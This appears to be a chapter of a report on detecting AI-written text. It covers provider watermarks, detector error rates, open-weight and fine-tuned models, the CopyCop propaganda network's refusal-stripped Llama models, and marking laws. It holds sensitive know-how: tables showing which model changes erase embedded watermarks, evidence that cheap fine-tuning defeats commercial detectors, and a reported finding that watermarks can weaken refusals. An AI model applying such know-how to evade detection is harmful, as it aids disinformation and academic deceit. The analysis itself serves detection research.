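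According to *Watermarks Without Verification*, the most prominent objection came from programmers who worried that a watermark would inevitably damage code. Anthropic replied that the watermark doesn't act where code needs an exact term. It can affect arbitrary choices, such as the wording of a comment, but these rarely change what a program does.

A subtler objection is that the average over all keys matters little to users if the provider always uses one key. That key always favours the same continuation after the same few words. 樊 notes that under some earlier methods, the key and the context could completely determine the next word, so a user who asked for ten different opening lines might get much less variety than without a watermark. The entropy budget in textGrain and Mistral's multiple keys both address this problem, which suggests that the companies take it seriously.

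User ratings could also miss rare effects. *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026) describes research which found that a watermark could change a model's behaviour and make it less secure. This might happen because the watermark affects the first words of a reply, which decide whether the model refuses or complies. If a model would otherwise refuse a dangerous request nine times in ten, a fixed key could repeatedly push it towards compliance. Average ratings over millions of harmless conversations would not reveal this. There is good evidence that watermarks leave ordinary prose intact, but their effect on replies to unusual requests is less settled.

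### Several keys and ambiguous results

Even if five providers cooperate, a teacher has no single test for their watermarks. Each provider has its own key, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral use different methods. A provider cannot safely publish its key, because anyone who had it could remove the watermark or forge it in human text. Each provider therefore has to run its detector itself or trust others to run it, and a teacher who doesn't know which model a student used has to try every detector.

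False alarms then add up, as they did for the groups of classifiers. If five detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1% and err independently, together they wrongly flag 4.9% of human texts, or 44 of the 900 honest essays. Keeping the total near 1% requires a rate of about 0.2% for each detector. This is manageable with few providers, and a shared service could send each text to all of them. But that would expose every essay or manuscript to several companies, unless those companies let the service run their detectors.

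A positive result shows that a particular provider's model was probably involved, but not how. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that Claude's watermark can appear on text that the model only proofread, which the Act exempts from marking. Anthropic agrees, but expects light corrections to leave too few of Claude's own choices for the watermark to be detected. A translation by Claude carries the full mark even if a person wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of press officers who draft a release and have Claude tidy it up.

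Even measuring how much of a text came from AI wouldn't fully settle how to classify it. Adobe's *The AI watermark paradox* asks how to classify an article if AI wrote 70% of the first draft and only 15% of those words remained in the final version. OpenAI warns that its watermark cannot show how much of a passage a person wrote.

A negative result is even less informative, because a detector can miss AI-written text that is short or heavily edited. The text may also come from ChatGPT outside Europe, from a provider whose detector nobody consulted, or from a model without a watermark. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, expects watermarks to produce both false positives and false negatives.

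Suppose that models with a watermark wrote 60 of the 100 AI essays in the usual example of 1,000 essays, and that the detectors find 80% of the marks. They flag 48 AI essays and, at an overall false-positive rate of 1%, 9 human-written ones. Of the 943 essays that are not flagged, 52 are AI-written. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that AI wrote an essay only from 10% to 5.5%, which is weak evidence of a human author. Even if the detectors found every mark, that probability would still be above 4% because of the 40 essays from unmarked models.

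## What changes when model weights are public

Watermarks and stored records depend on the model running on the provider's own machines. Once the weights are public, other people can run the model on theirs, which is why public weights appear in premise 5 as a threat to the argument. Many people use such a model unchanged or compress it to fit a cheaper machine. This hardly changes its style, but no single party controls the model any more.

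### What a release takes away and what it adds

Someone who runs a model herself controls how it picks tokens, so she can leave the watermark out. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) that this defeats every watermark added during sampling. Google's free SynthID-Text software lets people who run open-weight models watermark their text, but it can't make them do so.

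The provider also has no stored answers to search and no account to close if a spammer uses the model. It cannot repair a mistake in published weights, because they stay in circulation as they are. If researchers found a way to strip Claude's watermark, by contrast, Anthropic could change the method for all future text.

A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers still controls the sampling, so it can watermark text and keep records just as OpenAI can. But provider-side methods fail when the person who wants the text runs the model themselves or uses a host that doesn't watermark its output.

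Publishing a model's weights mostly helps people who build classifiers. It saves them little money on samples, since 10,000 answers from a private model cost only about $50 at the price used earlier. The larger benefit is that nobody can cut off their access. They can try any prompt or sampling setting and return to the same model years later, whereas a private provider might have withdrawn its model by then or replaced it with another under the same name.

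When a model's weights are public, probability tests can use that model's exact probabilities instead of approximating them with another model, which loses evidence at every token. The person running the test still doesn't know the prompt or the exact distribution of human writing.

Publishing a model's weights does not by itself make its text familiar to detectors. Classifiers missed nearly all of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though every detector company could start collecting samples on the day the model was released.

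In the earlier example of 100 AI-written essays, 40 came from models without a watermark, and no provider's detector could find any of them. If all 40 came from one unmodified open-weight model, a classifier that catches 99% of that model's text would find 39 or 40 of them. Publishing a model's weights therefore weakens watermarks and stored records much more than it weakens classifiers, as long as users don't change the model's style.

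### Marks built into the weights

A provider can try to make the watermark part of the model, so that the model's own probabilities favour the secret pattern and any ordinary program reproduces it. One way to do this is a form of distillation:

1. The provider takes its finished model and calculates what the next-token probabilities would be with a green-list watermark switched on.
2. It trains a copy of the model to produce those altered probabilities directly, by making the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two as small as possible.
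3. It publishes the copy and keeps the key.

The copy in effect memorises which tokens the key favours after each preceding token. The usual green-list detector then works on its text.

Another method, GaussMark, needs no training. The provider adds small random numbers, generated from a key, to some of the model's weights. To test a text, the provider calculates the direction in which those weights would have to move to make the text more probable. This direction tends to line up with the added numbers if the marked model wrote the text, and is unrelated to them otherwise. The test is slower than counting green tokens because it requires running the model.

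Gloaguen and colleagues tested how well such marks survive the changes that users commonly make to a model. They marked a small version of Llama 2, changed it in these ways, and had each changed model write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table gives the share of passages in which the detector found the mark, at a false-positive rate of 5%. "Light" fine-tuning refers to LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them.

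| Change to the marked model | Distilled green list | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Removal of half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Even blend with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Light fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 86% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

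Compression is designed to preserve a model's behaviour, so it also preserves the watermark. Fine-tuning on unwatermarked text weakens the watermark, even if the user doesn't know it exists, because it trains the model towards ordinary word choices. Fine-tuning on mathematics did less harm to the watermark in general prose (the distilled version was still at 75% after 500 steps of full fine-tuning), but weakened it considerably in mathematical text. The watermark fades fastest in the kind of writing the user trained the model to do, which is presumably what the user wants the model for.

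Training a model on more marked predictions modestly improves the mark's survival under fine-tuning. In a trial with the much smaller GPT-2, Gloaguen and colleagues trained one copy on the usual 40 million tokens of marked predictions and another on about 9 billion, more than 200 times as many. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector found the mark in 47% of the first copy's passages and 63% of the second's, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

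Several of the same researchers later addressed blending, or *merging*, in which users average the weights of two or more models to combine their skills. More than 40,000 merged models are on Hugging Face. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, rehearse the merge during training. If θ stands for the weights of the copy and θ₀ for those of the unmarked original, each training step forms the blend

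αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

with a random α, measures how well the blend reproduces the watermark, and adjusts θ accordingly. In their tests on merged models, this raised the share of marked texts that the detector found by 25 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning alone was still very damaging. Detection fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects.

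Other recent methods have the same weakness. *OpenStamp* (2026) puts the mark in the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into a score for each token, and reports that the mark withstands fine-tuning better than earlier ones. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) tested this method on two models. The mark survived compression or the removal of 30% of the weights in 86% to 95% of texts, but after 500 steps of light fine-tuning it survived in 29% of one model's texts and 12% of the other's. *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes a method that still detects 70% of marked texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best older method tested against it. Those detection rates come with a 5% false positive rate, which would mean falsely accusing 45 of the 900 honest students in the usual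 example.

These marks would probably work on text from people who use a downloaded model unchanged. A good classifier already catches most of that text, but a mark's false-positive rate need not depend on how a particular person writes. A mark that fades after a few hundred training steps gives little protection against someone who wants to remove it, and none if the provider has ever released an unmarked version of the same model.

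### Traces of a watermark in another model

Watermarks can also spread unintentionally from one model to another. If a developer trains an open-weight model on answers from a watermarked chatbot, the new model picks up a faint preference for the green tokens that are overrepresented in those answers. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that the chatbot's provider can detect this preference.

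They had a version of Llama 2 write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned the older Llama 1 on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. The usual watermark test on Llama 1's output was not sensitive enough, so they fed marked text by Llama 2 into the fine-tuned Llama 1 and checked whether each token it predicted was green. This recreates the contexts in which the model would have learned to prefer green tokens. They counted each combination of tokens only once, because repeated phrases otherwise produced strong false alarms for models that had never been trained on marked text.

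The test found the trace when only 5% of the training data was marked, with less than one chance in 100,000 of a false alarm. The tester did not need to know which answers the developer had used. The method works because it can examine so many tokens. With a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, 225,000 predictions would include 56,250 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 205. An excess of about 880 green tokens, which raises their share from 25% to 25.4%, is enough for a one-in-100,000 result. In a 200-token essay, the same preference would add less than one green token, well below the standard deviation of six.

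The trace therefore shows where a model came from, but not who wrote a particular essay. It is also easier to find in an open-weight model. When Sander and colleagues could see only the new model's answers, they could find the trace only if at least 10% of the training data was marked. Further fine-tuning on human text weakened the evidence without removing it: with 10% marked data, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻⁸. Watermarks whose lists depend on four preceding tokens instead of one or two left a much fainter trace.

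Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting millions of exchanges from Claude, and it now watermarks nearly everything Claude writes. Sander and colleagues did not test Anthropic's watermark, but if training on text that carries it also leaves detectable traces in a model, Anthropic could check whether a newly published model had learned from Claude. The result would also help detector makers, because a model trained on Claude's answers probably sounds like Claude.

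### CopyCop, an influence network with its own models

CopyCop is a network of fake news websites that promotes Russian positions, chiefly opposition to Western support for Ukraine. It is one of the few documented cases in which a propaganda operation appears to have moved from commercial AI services to open-weight models on its own machines. According to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, the network set up more than 300 websites that year, many of them posing as local newspapers in the United States, France and Germany. Recorded Future judges that the sites are very likely run by John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence. In a rebuttal to a New York Times article, Dougan said that he owned the websites in question but denied that they belonged to a Russian influence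 operation (summarised in Recorded Future, 2024).

Researchers at Clemson University first identified the network, and later investigators linked its sites by how they were set up. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*, the sites in 2024 used Russian hosting and had overlapping security certificates, which suggested a single operator, and known Russian propaganda outlets promoted their articles. By then the network was publishing more than 19,000 articles a month. In 2025, Recorded Future found 35 American-themed sites registered on the same day that almost certainly used the same server. At least 43 throwaway email addresses linked clusters of the French sites.

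The evidence for the models is of a different kind, and some of it is weaker:

- One article still contained a model's reply to its instructions, including the statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Another ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary".
- A server tied to Dougan had a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with models that people run themselves.
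- A television interview showed a script on Dougan's screen that called Ollama, which also runs models locally.
- At a public meeting in Moscow, Dougan complained of Western bias in AI models. He mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train on.

Together, these findings are good evidence that the network ran its own Llama models. Recorded Future also names two likely candidates, both versions of Llama 3 modified to remove the tendency to refuse requests. This identification is closer to a guess, since it rests on the two models' popularity and the January 2023 date. That date doesn't exactly match Llama's own cutoff, and models often output incorrect cutoff dates.

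CopyCop's operators ran their own models, so Meta had no records of their use to search and no accounts to close. But the operators still had to register domains, rent servers and attract readers, and investigators could follow those traces without deciding who or what had written any article. Running their own models may also have made the operators easier to catch. Recorded Future notes that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and the model's leftover replies suggest that the operators struggled to get clean output.

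This kind of evidence works best against large operations. A student who writes one essay with a model on her laptop registers no domains, and her teacher has only the text and perhaps her earlier work. The case is also weak evidence about operators who made fewer mistakes, since investigators may not have found them.

### The case for open weights

Traceability is only one consideration in deciding whether to publish a model, and much of what researchers know about detection depends on published models. For example, Reinhart and colleagues could trace the assistant style to post-training only because Meta had released versions of Llama from before and after that step. Binoculars and the detector that Quaremba and colleagues built on Llama 3 both need a model whose internal numbers outsiders can read.

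Open weights also help protect privacy, because a hospital or law firm can run a model on its own machines without sending confidential documents outside the organization. Such users want to avoid creating the stored answers that would help a provider trace text. Open weights also limit the power of the few companies that can afford to train leading models, because customers can switch to a cheaper host and no provider can withdraw a model that customers already have.

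A provider that publishes a model's weights permanently loses its best means of tracing what people write with that model. People who want unmarked text can already choose from many capable open models, so withholding another of similar quality and style would do very little to make text traceable. The case for withholding is stronger for a model that writes much better than the existing open ones, or in a style that no detector has been trained to recognize.

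### Who has to mark AI text

The European Union, California and China have all written rules for marking AI-generated content, but none of these rules bans the release of a text model that doesn't mark its output.

| Rules | Do the marking duties cover text? | Who is bound | Who is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Yes | Providers of text-generating systems in the EU, including systems built on open weights | A developer that releases only the weights |
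| California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, amended by SB 1000) | No, only images, video and audio | Makers of generative AI that is publicly accessible in California | Makers of text-only models, in practice |
| California's AB 853, for hosting platforms | Apparently not | From January 2027, websites that offer weights or code for download | People who run a downloaded model |
| China's labelling measures | Yes | Public AI services in mainland China, platforms that carry their output, and users who post it | Developers that publish weights without offering a service there |

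The European rule depends on the difference between a model and a system. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other duties but not from Article 50. According to the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A company that builds a chatbot on DeepSeek's weights and offers it in Europe under its own name is therefore a provider and must mark the text, which it can do with an ordinary watermark. It is less clear whether this duty applies to a company that only rents out a running model to other developers, who make the products the public sees.

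The preamble also says that a model's developer can make compliance easier by building the marking into the model itself. That would suit a company that builds on the weights unchanged, but the durability tests suggest that a company that fine-tunes the model first should add its own watermark.

Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have formally judged the Code of Practice adequate for showing compliance. But the Code commits only its signatories. These include Google, Meta and Mistral, which also release open-weight models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have made no promise under the Code about the weights they publish.

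California's AI Transparency Act defines generative AI to include systems that write text, but its duties to mark content and provide a checking tool cover only images, video and audio, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. When the law took effect in August 2026, it applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold on 30 September, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Small developers now have the same duties as large ones, but those duties still don't cover text. One reason may be technical. In *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of the draft bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered it "far less clear" how to watermark text than images or video.

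SB 1000 also shows how hard it is to enforce such duties once other people have the model. A provider that knows an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking has 72 hours to end the licence or send the licensee a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to restore the marking or stop using the system. Morrison Foerster notes that the provider has no duty to look for violations. Someone who downloads a model anonymously is unlikely to receive a notice.

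The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) takes a more promising approach by regulating the websites that distribute models. Thousands of people may modify a model, but most of them publish the result on Hugging Face. The bill forbids hosting platforms from knowingly offering a system that does not place the disclosures the Act requires. The Act requires none for text, so a text-only model should be unaffected. A legislature could extend the rule to text, but hosts would then need a way to check that each upload still carried a working mark, and fine-tuned models would often fail the check.

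China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text explicitly. Where AI text could mislead the public, a service must add a visible notice to the text or to the screen around it. It must also record the text's origin in the file's metadata, which is lost when someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot into an email. The rules encourage hidden watermarks but don't require them. A user can ask for a version without the visible notice, but the service must then keep a log for at least six months.

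These duties apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they cover DeepSeek's own chatbot there. Neither they nor California's duties cover an American who runs the same model at home.

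## What changes when models are customised

Classifiers can still detect text from models with public weights as long as most people don't change the model's style. People usually change it by fine-tuning. Training a model further on a novelist's books, or on a few thousand social media posts, preserves most of its general ability but can replace much of the assistant style that detectors rely on.

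### What fine-tuning does and what it costs

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make a new set of examples more probable, as pretraining does with far more text. Let A be the distribution of an author's writing and P the model's. The average penalty per token that training tries to reduce is then

(entropy of A) + KL(A,P)

Training a model on an author's text can't change how unpredictable the author is, so it can lower the loss only by reducing KL(A,P), the distance between the author A and the model P. A detector that has to tell the model from this author relies on KL(P,A), the same distance measured in the other direction. Both distances are zero if the two write identically. Someone who fine-tunes a model only to get better prose therefore also tends to weaken the evidence a detector needs.

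High costs keep the number of leading providers low, but customising a model is so cheap that cost does almost nothing to limit the number of customised models. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, put the cost of fine-tuning a model on social media posts at between 3 cents and $26, and the time at between ten minutes and three hours. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned models on the complete works of single authors. Training a model and having it write 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author. The median was $81, about a 500,000th of the $40 million for GPT-4's final training run.

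Fine-tuning does not require public weights either. Both groups of researchers customised GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, where a customer uploads examples and OpenAI does the training. OpenAI keeps the weights and runs the customised model, so it could still watermark the text, keep records or refuse the job.

### Many styles from few providers

Market concentration describes how few providers supply the text. Detection depends more on *stylistic concentration*, the extent to which the text comes in a few recognisable styles. Fine-tuning can lower stylistic concentration without affecting market concentration.

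In the invented market of five providers used earlier, the leader produces 60% of all AI text and the effective number of providers is 2.5. Suppose half of the leader's text now comes from customers using 1,000 equally popular customised models, each with its own style. The effective number of providers stays at 2.5, but the effective number of styles rises from 2.5 to 7.5. A detector trained only on the five standard models now covers 70% of the text instead of all of it. If it catches 99% of the text from those models and 3% of the rest, its recall is about 70%.

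The 3% in this example is the share of texts from fine-tuned models that Pangram detected in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study. Other studies found less extreme results, which varied with the length of the text and the detector's training.

### Fine-tuned posts on social media

Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada considered someone who fakes public support for a cause by flooding a platform with posts. They collected 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022 on eleven controversial topics, such as abortion and Brexit. Two models from OpenAI and two from Meta then wrote posts on the same topics, expressing the same opinions. The researchers also fine-tuned each model on up to 2,000 unrelated tweets and had it write posts again. They fine-tuned the models only to make the posts realistic, and used no other means of avoiding detection.

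The table gives the share of posts that two detectors classified correctly. Humans wrote half of the posts, so guessing would score 50%. The first detector was a classifier trained on posts from the same model it was tested on. The second was GPTZero, which had no such training.

| Source model | Trained classifier: original model | Trained classifier: fine-tuned model | GPTZero: original model | GPTZero: fine-tuned model |
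|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% | 74.1% | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 99.2% | 80.3% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 99.0% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 49.8% |

The classifier recognised nearly all the original models' posts, so the lack of evidence in short texts can't be the whole explanation. Those posts differed from people's in obvious ways. GPT-4o used far more emojis, wrote longer posts and rarely included links or mentioned other users. Fine-tuning removed most of these differences. Human readers found both versions hard to identify. Participants in an online study were right 61% of the time with posts from the original GPT-4o and 54% with posts from the fine-tuned version.

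These results cover only English posts on one platform. Longer texts would give the trained classifier more evidence, but they might not help a detector that wasn't trained on the model's writing.

### Models trained on a single author

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested longer texts, up to 450 words. They asked writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate well-known authors, and gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task. The instructions included 20 passages by the author and a description of the author's style. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on each author's books for 30 living authors, including Margaret Atwood and Haruki Murakami.

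Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts and 3% of those from fine-tuned models. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted texts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Both sets were imitations, so the request to imitate someone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also had the ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrases in the fine-tuned models' texts, but this did not bring back a style that the detectors recognised.

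The sample had only 30 fine-tuned texts, one from each customised model. The 3% figure therefore represents a single text, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 17%. The prompted texts also came from more models and imitated more authors. Neither weakness could plausibly explain a drop from 97% to 3%.

Fine-tuning also changed readers' preferences. Readers with creative-writing training strongly preferred the human excerpts to AI excerpts produced by prompting. When the AI text came from a fine-tuned model, the estimated chance that they would prefer it was 58% for quality and 74% for closeness to the author's style. For other college-educated readers, the figures were 70% and 80%. At least for short excerpts, these results contradict Spero's argument that people who avoid the familiar leading models have to accept worse writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that a publishable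 novel would still need a good deal of human steering and editing.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* that fine-tuning a model can lead detectors to rate its text as more human than text written by people. They fine-tuned three small open-weight models on the work of seven classic authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, and ran seven probability tests on the output. The tests' average AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49, depending on the model, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing. One test, Fast-DetectGPT, scored 0.087 on text from a Qwen model, meaning it nearly always rated the imitation as more human than the real author's prose.

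A score that low means the two kinds of text still differ measurably. Reversing the test's verdicts would give an AUROC of 0.913, but the detector's user would first have to know that this kind of model was in use. Two classifiers trained on ordinary AI text did little better than guessing. However, Gao and colleagues started from base models, and detectors often classify base-model text as human anyway, so fine-tuning may explain only part of the failure.

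### Traits that survive fine-tuning

One reply to these findings is that a customised model keeps some habits of the model it came from. The best evidence comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomHunter*, first confirmed the problem: after they fine-tuned Llama 2 on 11.3 million tokens of scientific abstracts, one existing detector's accuracy on its text fell by 41%. But they also noticed that models with the same origin still assigned similar probabilities to the same text. They built a detector, PhantomHunter, to use this resemblance:

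1. It runs the text through the original versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral and records the probability that each assigns to every token.
2. From these probabilities, it estimates how likely the text is to come from each of the three model families.
3. A separate part of the detector for each family judges whether the text is human or AI-written.
4. It averages the three judgments, giving more weight to the likelier families.

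Shi and colleagues trained a detector, PhantomHunter, on text from the original models and from versions fine-tuned on some subjects, then tested it on versions fine-tuned on another subject. It caught 99% of the text from these versions at a false-positive rate of 1%. Four commercial detectors caught between 33% and 70%. PhantomHunter was much worse at identifying which model family the text came from, which suggests that a detector can recognise a customised model's text as AI-written without identifying the model's family.

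Dawkins and colleagues got a less encouraging result. A classifier trained on posts from one fine-tuned Llama model was 86.4% accurate on that model's posts. Its accuracy fell to 78.2% when it was trained instead on posts from a sister model, fine-tuned on more tweets from the same collection. For probability tests, the original Llama was a better stand-in for the fine-tuned model than a sister model was.

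The two studies used very different texts, since abstracts and answers to questions are longer than tweets. Shi and colleagues tested PhantomHunter only on models from families it had been trained on. The three original models they used, each with about seven billion parameters, are now old.

PhantomHunter also needs the original model's weights to compute the probabilities. It can do this for a version of Llama that someone fine-tuned at home, but not for a version of GPT-4o customised through OpenAI. Shi and colleagues added texts from GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose probabilities they couldn't compute, to the training data. The detector caught 93% of GPT-4o mini's texts and 81% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although it had already seen examples of their writing. Public weights therefore help outsiders recognise fine-tuned versions of a model, although they also make it easier to avoid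 watermarks. When a model is customised through a private service, the provider is in the best position to run such a test.

### Learning from samples

The other reply is that a detector can learn to recognise a customised model's text, like any other model's, once its makers have samples. This can work poorly on short texts. Dawkins and colleagues' classifier was trained on posts from the model it had to detect, yet it classified only 71.6% of the test posts for GPT-4o correctly. That is still well above guessing, and a detector that judged an account by hundreds of posts could do much better.

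Training a classifier on text from one fine-tuned model also helps it detect text from others. Classifiers trained only on the original models' posts were between 50% and 56% accurate on the fine-tuned models' posts. Those trained on a different fine-tuned model's posts were mostly between 60% and 78% accurate, even when one model came from OpenAI and the other from Meta. However, all the fine-tuned models were trained on tweets from the same collection, so models fine-tuned on unrelated writing might have less in common.

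Detectors trained on difficult examples seem to handle easy ones too. In *TSM-Bench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) had ordinary models do specific Wikipedia editing tasks, such as summarising an article. The resulting text was closer to human writing than text from general requests. Detectors trained on it also recognised text from general requests, but detectors trained only on text from general requests relied on superficial signs and did poorly on the editing tasks. The study did not include fine-tuned models, but it suggests that a detector company could fine-tune many models itself and train on their output without losing much accuracy on ordinary AI text.

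Pangram already tries to make its training examples difficult. It trains on AI counterparts of human texts, which it compares to studying professional impersonators of Dostoevsky. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version of the classifier missed 0.2% of AI-written creative texts. The paper gives no separate result for fine-tuned models, so the figure doesn't show whether the classifier now catches texts like those in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study.

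If a private model has only one user, nobody else can collect samples of its output unless that user shares them or makes a mistake. Detector makers can only fine-tune similar models and hope that the resemblance is close enough. The argument that customised models keep the traits of their family holds up better, if the user started from a model with public weights and the detector covers that family.

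### Four kinds of customised model

A bank might fine-tune a chatbot to write short, friendly replies to customers. A detector could probably learn to recognise these replies, because anyone who talks to the chatbot can collect samples. It may not even need the samples. According to The Decoder, Spero says that Pangram's classifier responds to how a model organises a document, which a change of tone might not affect. Sun and colleagues' finding that models remain recognisable after translation supports this. The bank also has little reason to hide its use of AI. An assistant that only employees can use would be harder to sample, and very short replies would still be hard to detect.

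When a novelist uses a private model that writes in her style, the makers of a detector have no samples of its output. Detection is also harder because a publisher who wants to know whether she or the model wrote a chapter needs to compare it with her own writing, not with that of people in general. A classifier trained to recognise her style would also flag the chapters she wrote herself.

A whole novel might still contain enough evidence for someone with access to the model. If fine-tuning reduced the average gain per token to 0.0005 nats, a hundredth of the figure used in the discussion of detection theory, the detector would need about 18,400 tokens, or 14,000 words, to reach the same cut-off for an average text. A 100,000-word novel is long enough, but this calculation assumes exact knowledge of both the model and the writer's style. In practice, a publisher would learn more from the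 novelist's drafts and notes.

**One customised model with a million users** is little different from a new leading model. A detector company would soon hear of it and could collect samples cheaply. If the model imitated ordinary people's writing very well, single short posts might still escape detection. But a style that seems natural for one person becomes conspicuous when a million people share it, and the company can train its detector on all their texts.

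If a million people each used their own customised model, learning every model separately would be impractical. Gromadzki and colleagues considered it unreasonable to run a text through even 700,000 specialised detectors, and the makers would have no samples to train most of them. Detection would be easier if all the models came from one writing service that customises the same original model for each subscriber. A detector company could create 1,000 such models from different people's writing, for about $81,000 at Chakrabarty and colleagues' median price, and train one classifier on the output of all of them. This would work to the extent that the models share traits, which PhantomHunter's results support for longer texts from known model families. The service could also watermark everything its models write. If the million users had instead customised many different models on their own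 machines, a detector could rely on neither shared traits nor a watermark.

### How many people who publish text use fine-tuned models?

Nobody has a good count of how much text comes from customised models. Fireworks' figure of more than 40 trillion tokens a day shows that businesses use them heavily, but much of that text may be code or customer service. Dawkins and colleagues think malicious users probably already fine-tune models, because tutorials are easy to find. CopyCop's alleged operator said he had asked TASS for articles to use as training data, which is one documented sign of such plans.

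Many people who publish AI text evidently haven't disguised it. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes a study in which Chakrabarty's group compared the 200 highest-earning self-published books on Amazon that contained substantial detected AI text with 200 that contained none. At least some commercially successful authors therefore use models whose style a detector recognises. Chakrabarty and colleagues also mention a fantasy novel that was sold with a prompt left in the text, asking for a passage in another writer's style. Prompting a model in this way is easier than fine-tuning one.

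Detectors can't measure how many authors have switched to fine-tuned models. Suppose that AI wrote 1,000 books, 900 with prompted models and 100 with fine-tuned ones, and that a detector catches 97% of the prompted books and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. It would flag 876 books. If authors then used fine-tuned models for 500 of the 1,000, it would flag only 500, and AI writing would appear to have declined by 43%. Authors also have a reason to switch besides avoiding detection, because readers preferred the fine-tuned text. The companies that sell fine-tuning could estimate how many customers use it for prose, but not how many people fine-tune models for prose on their own machines.
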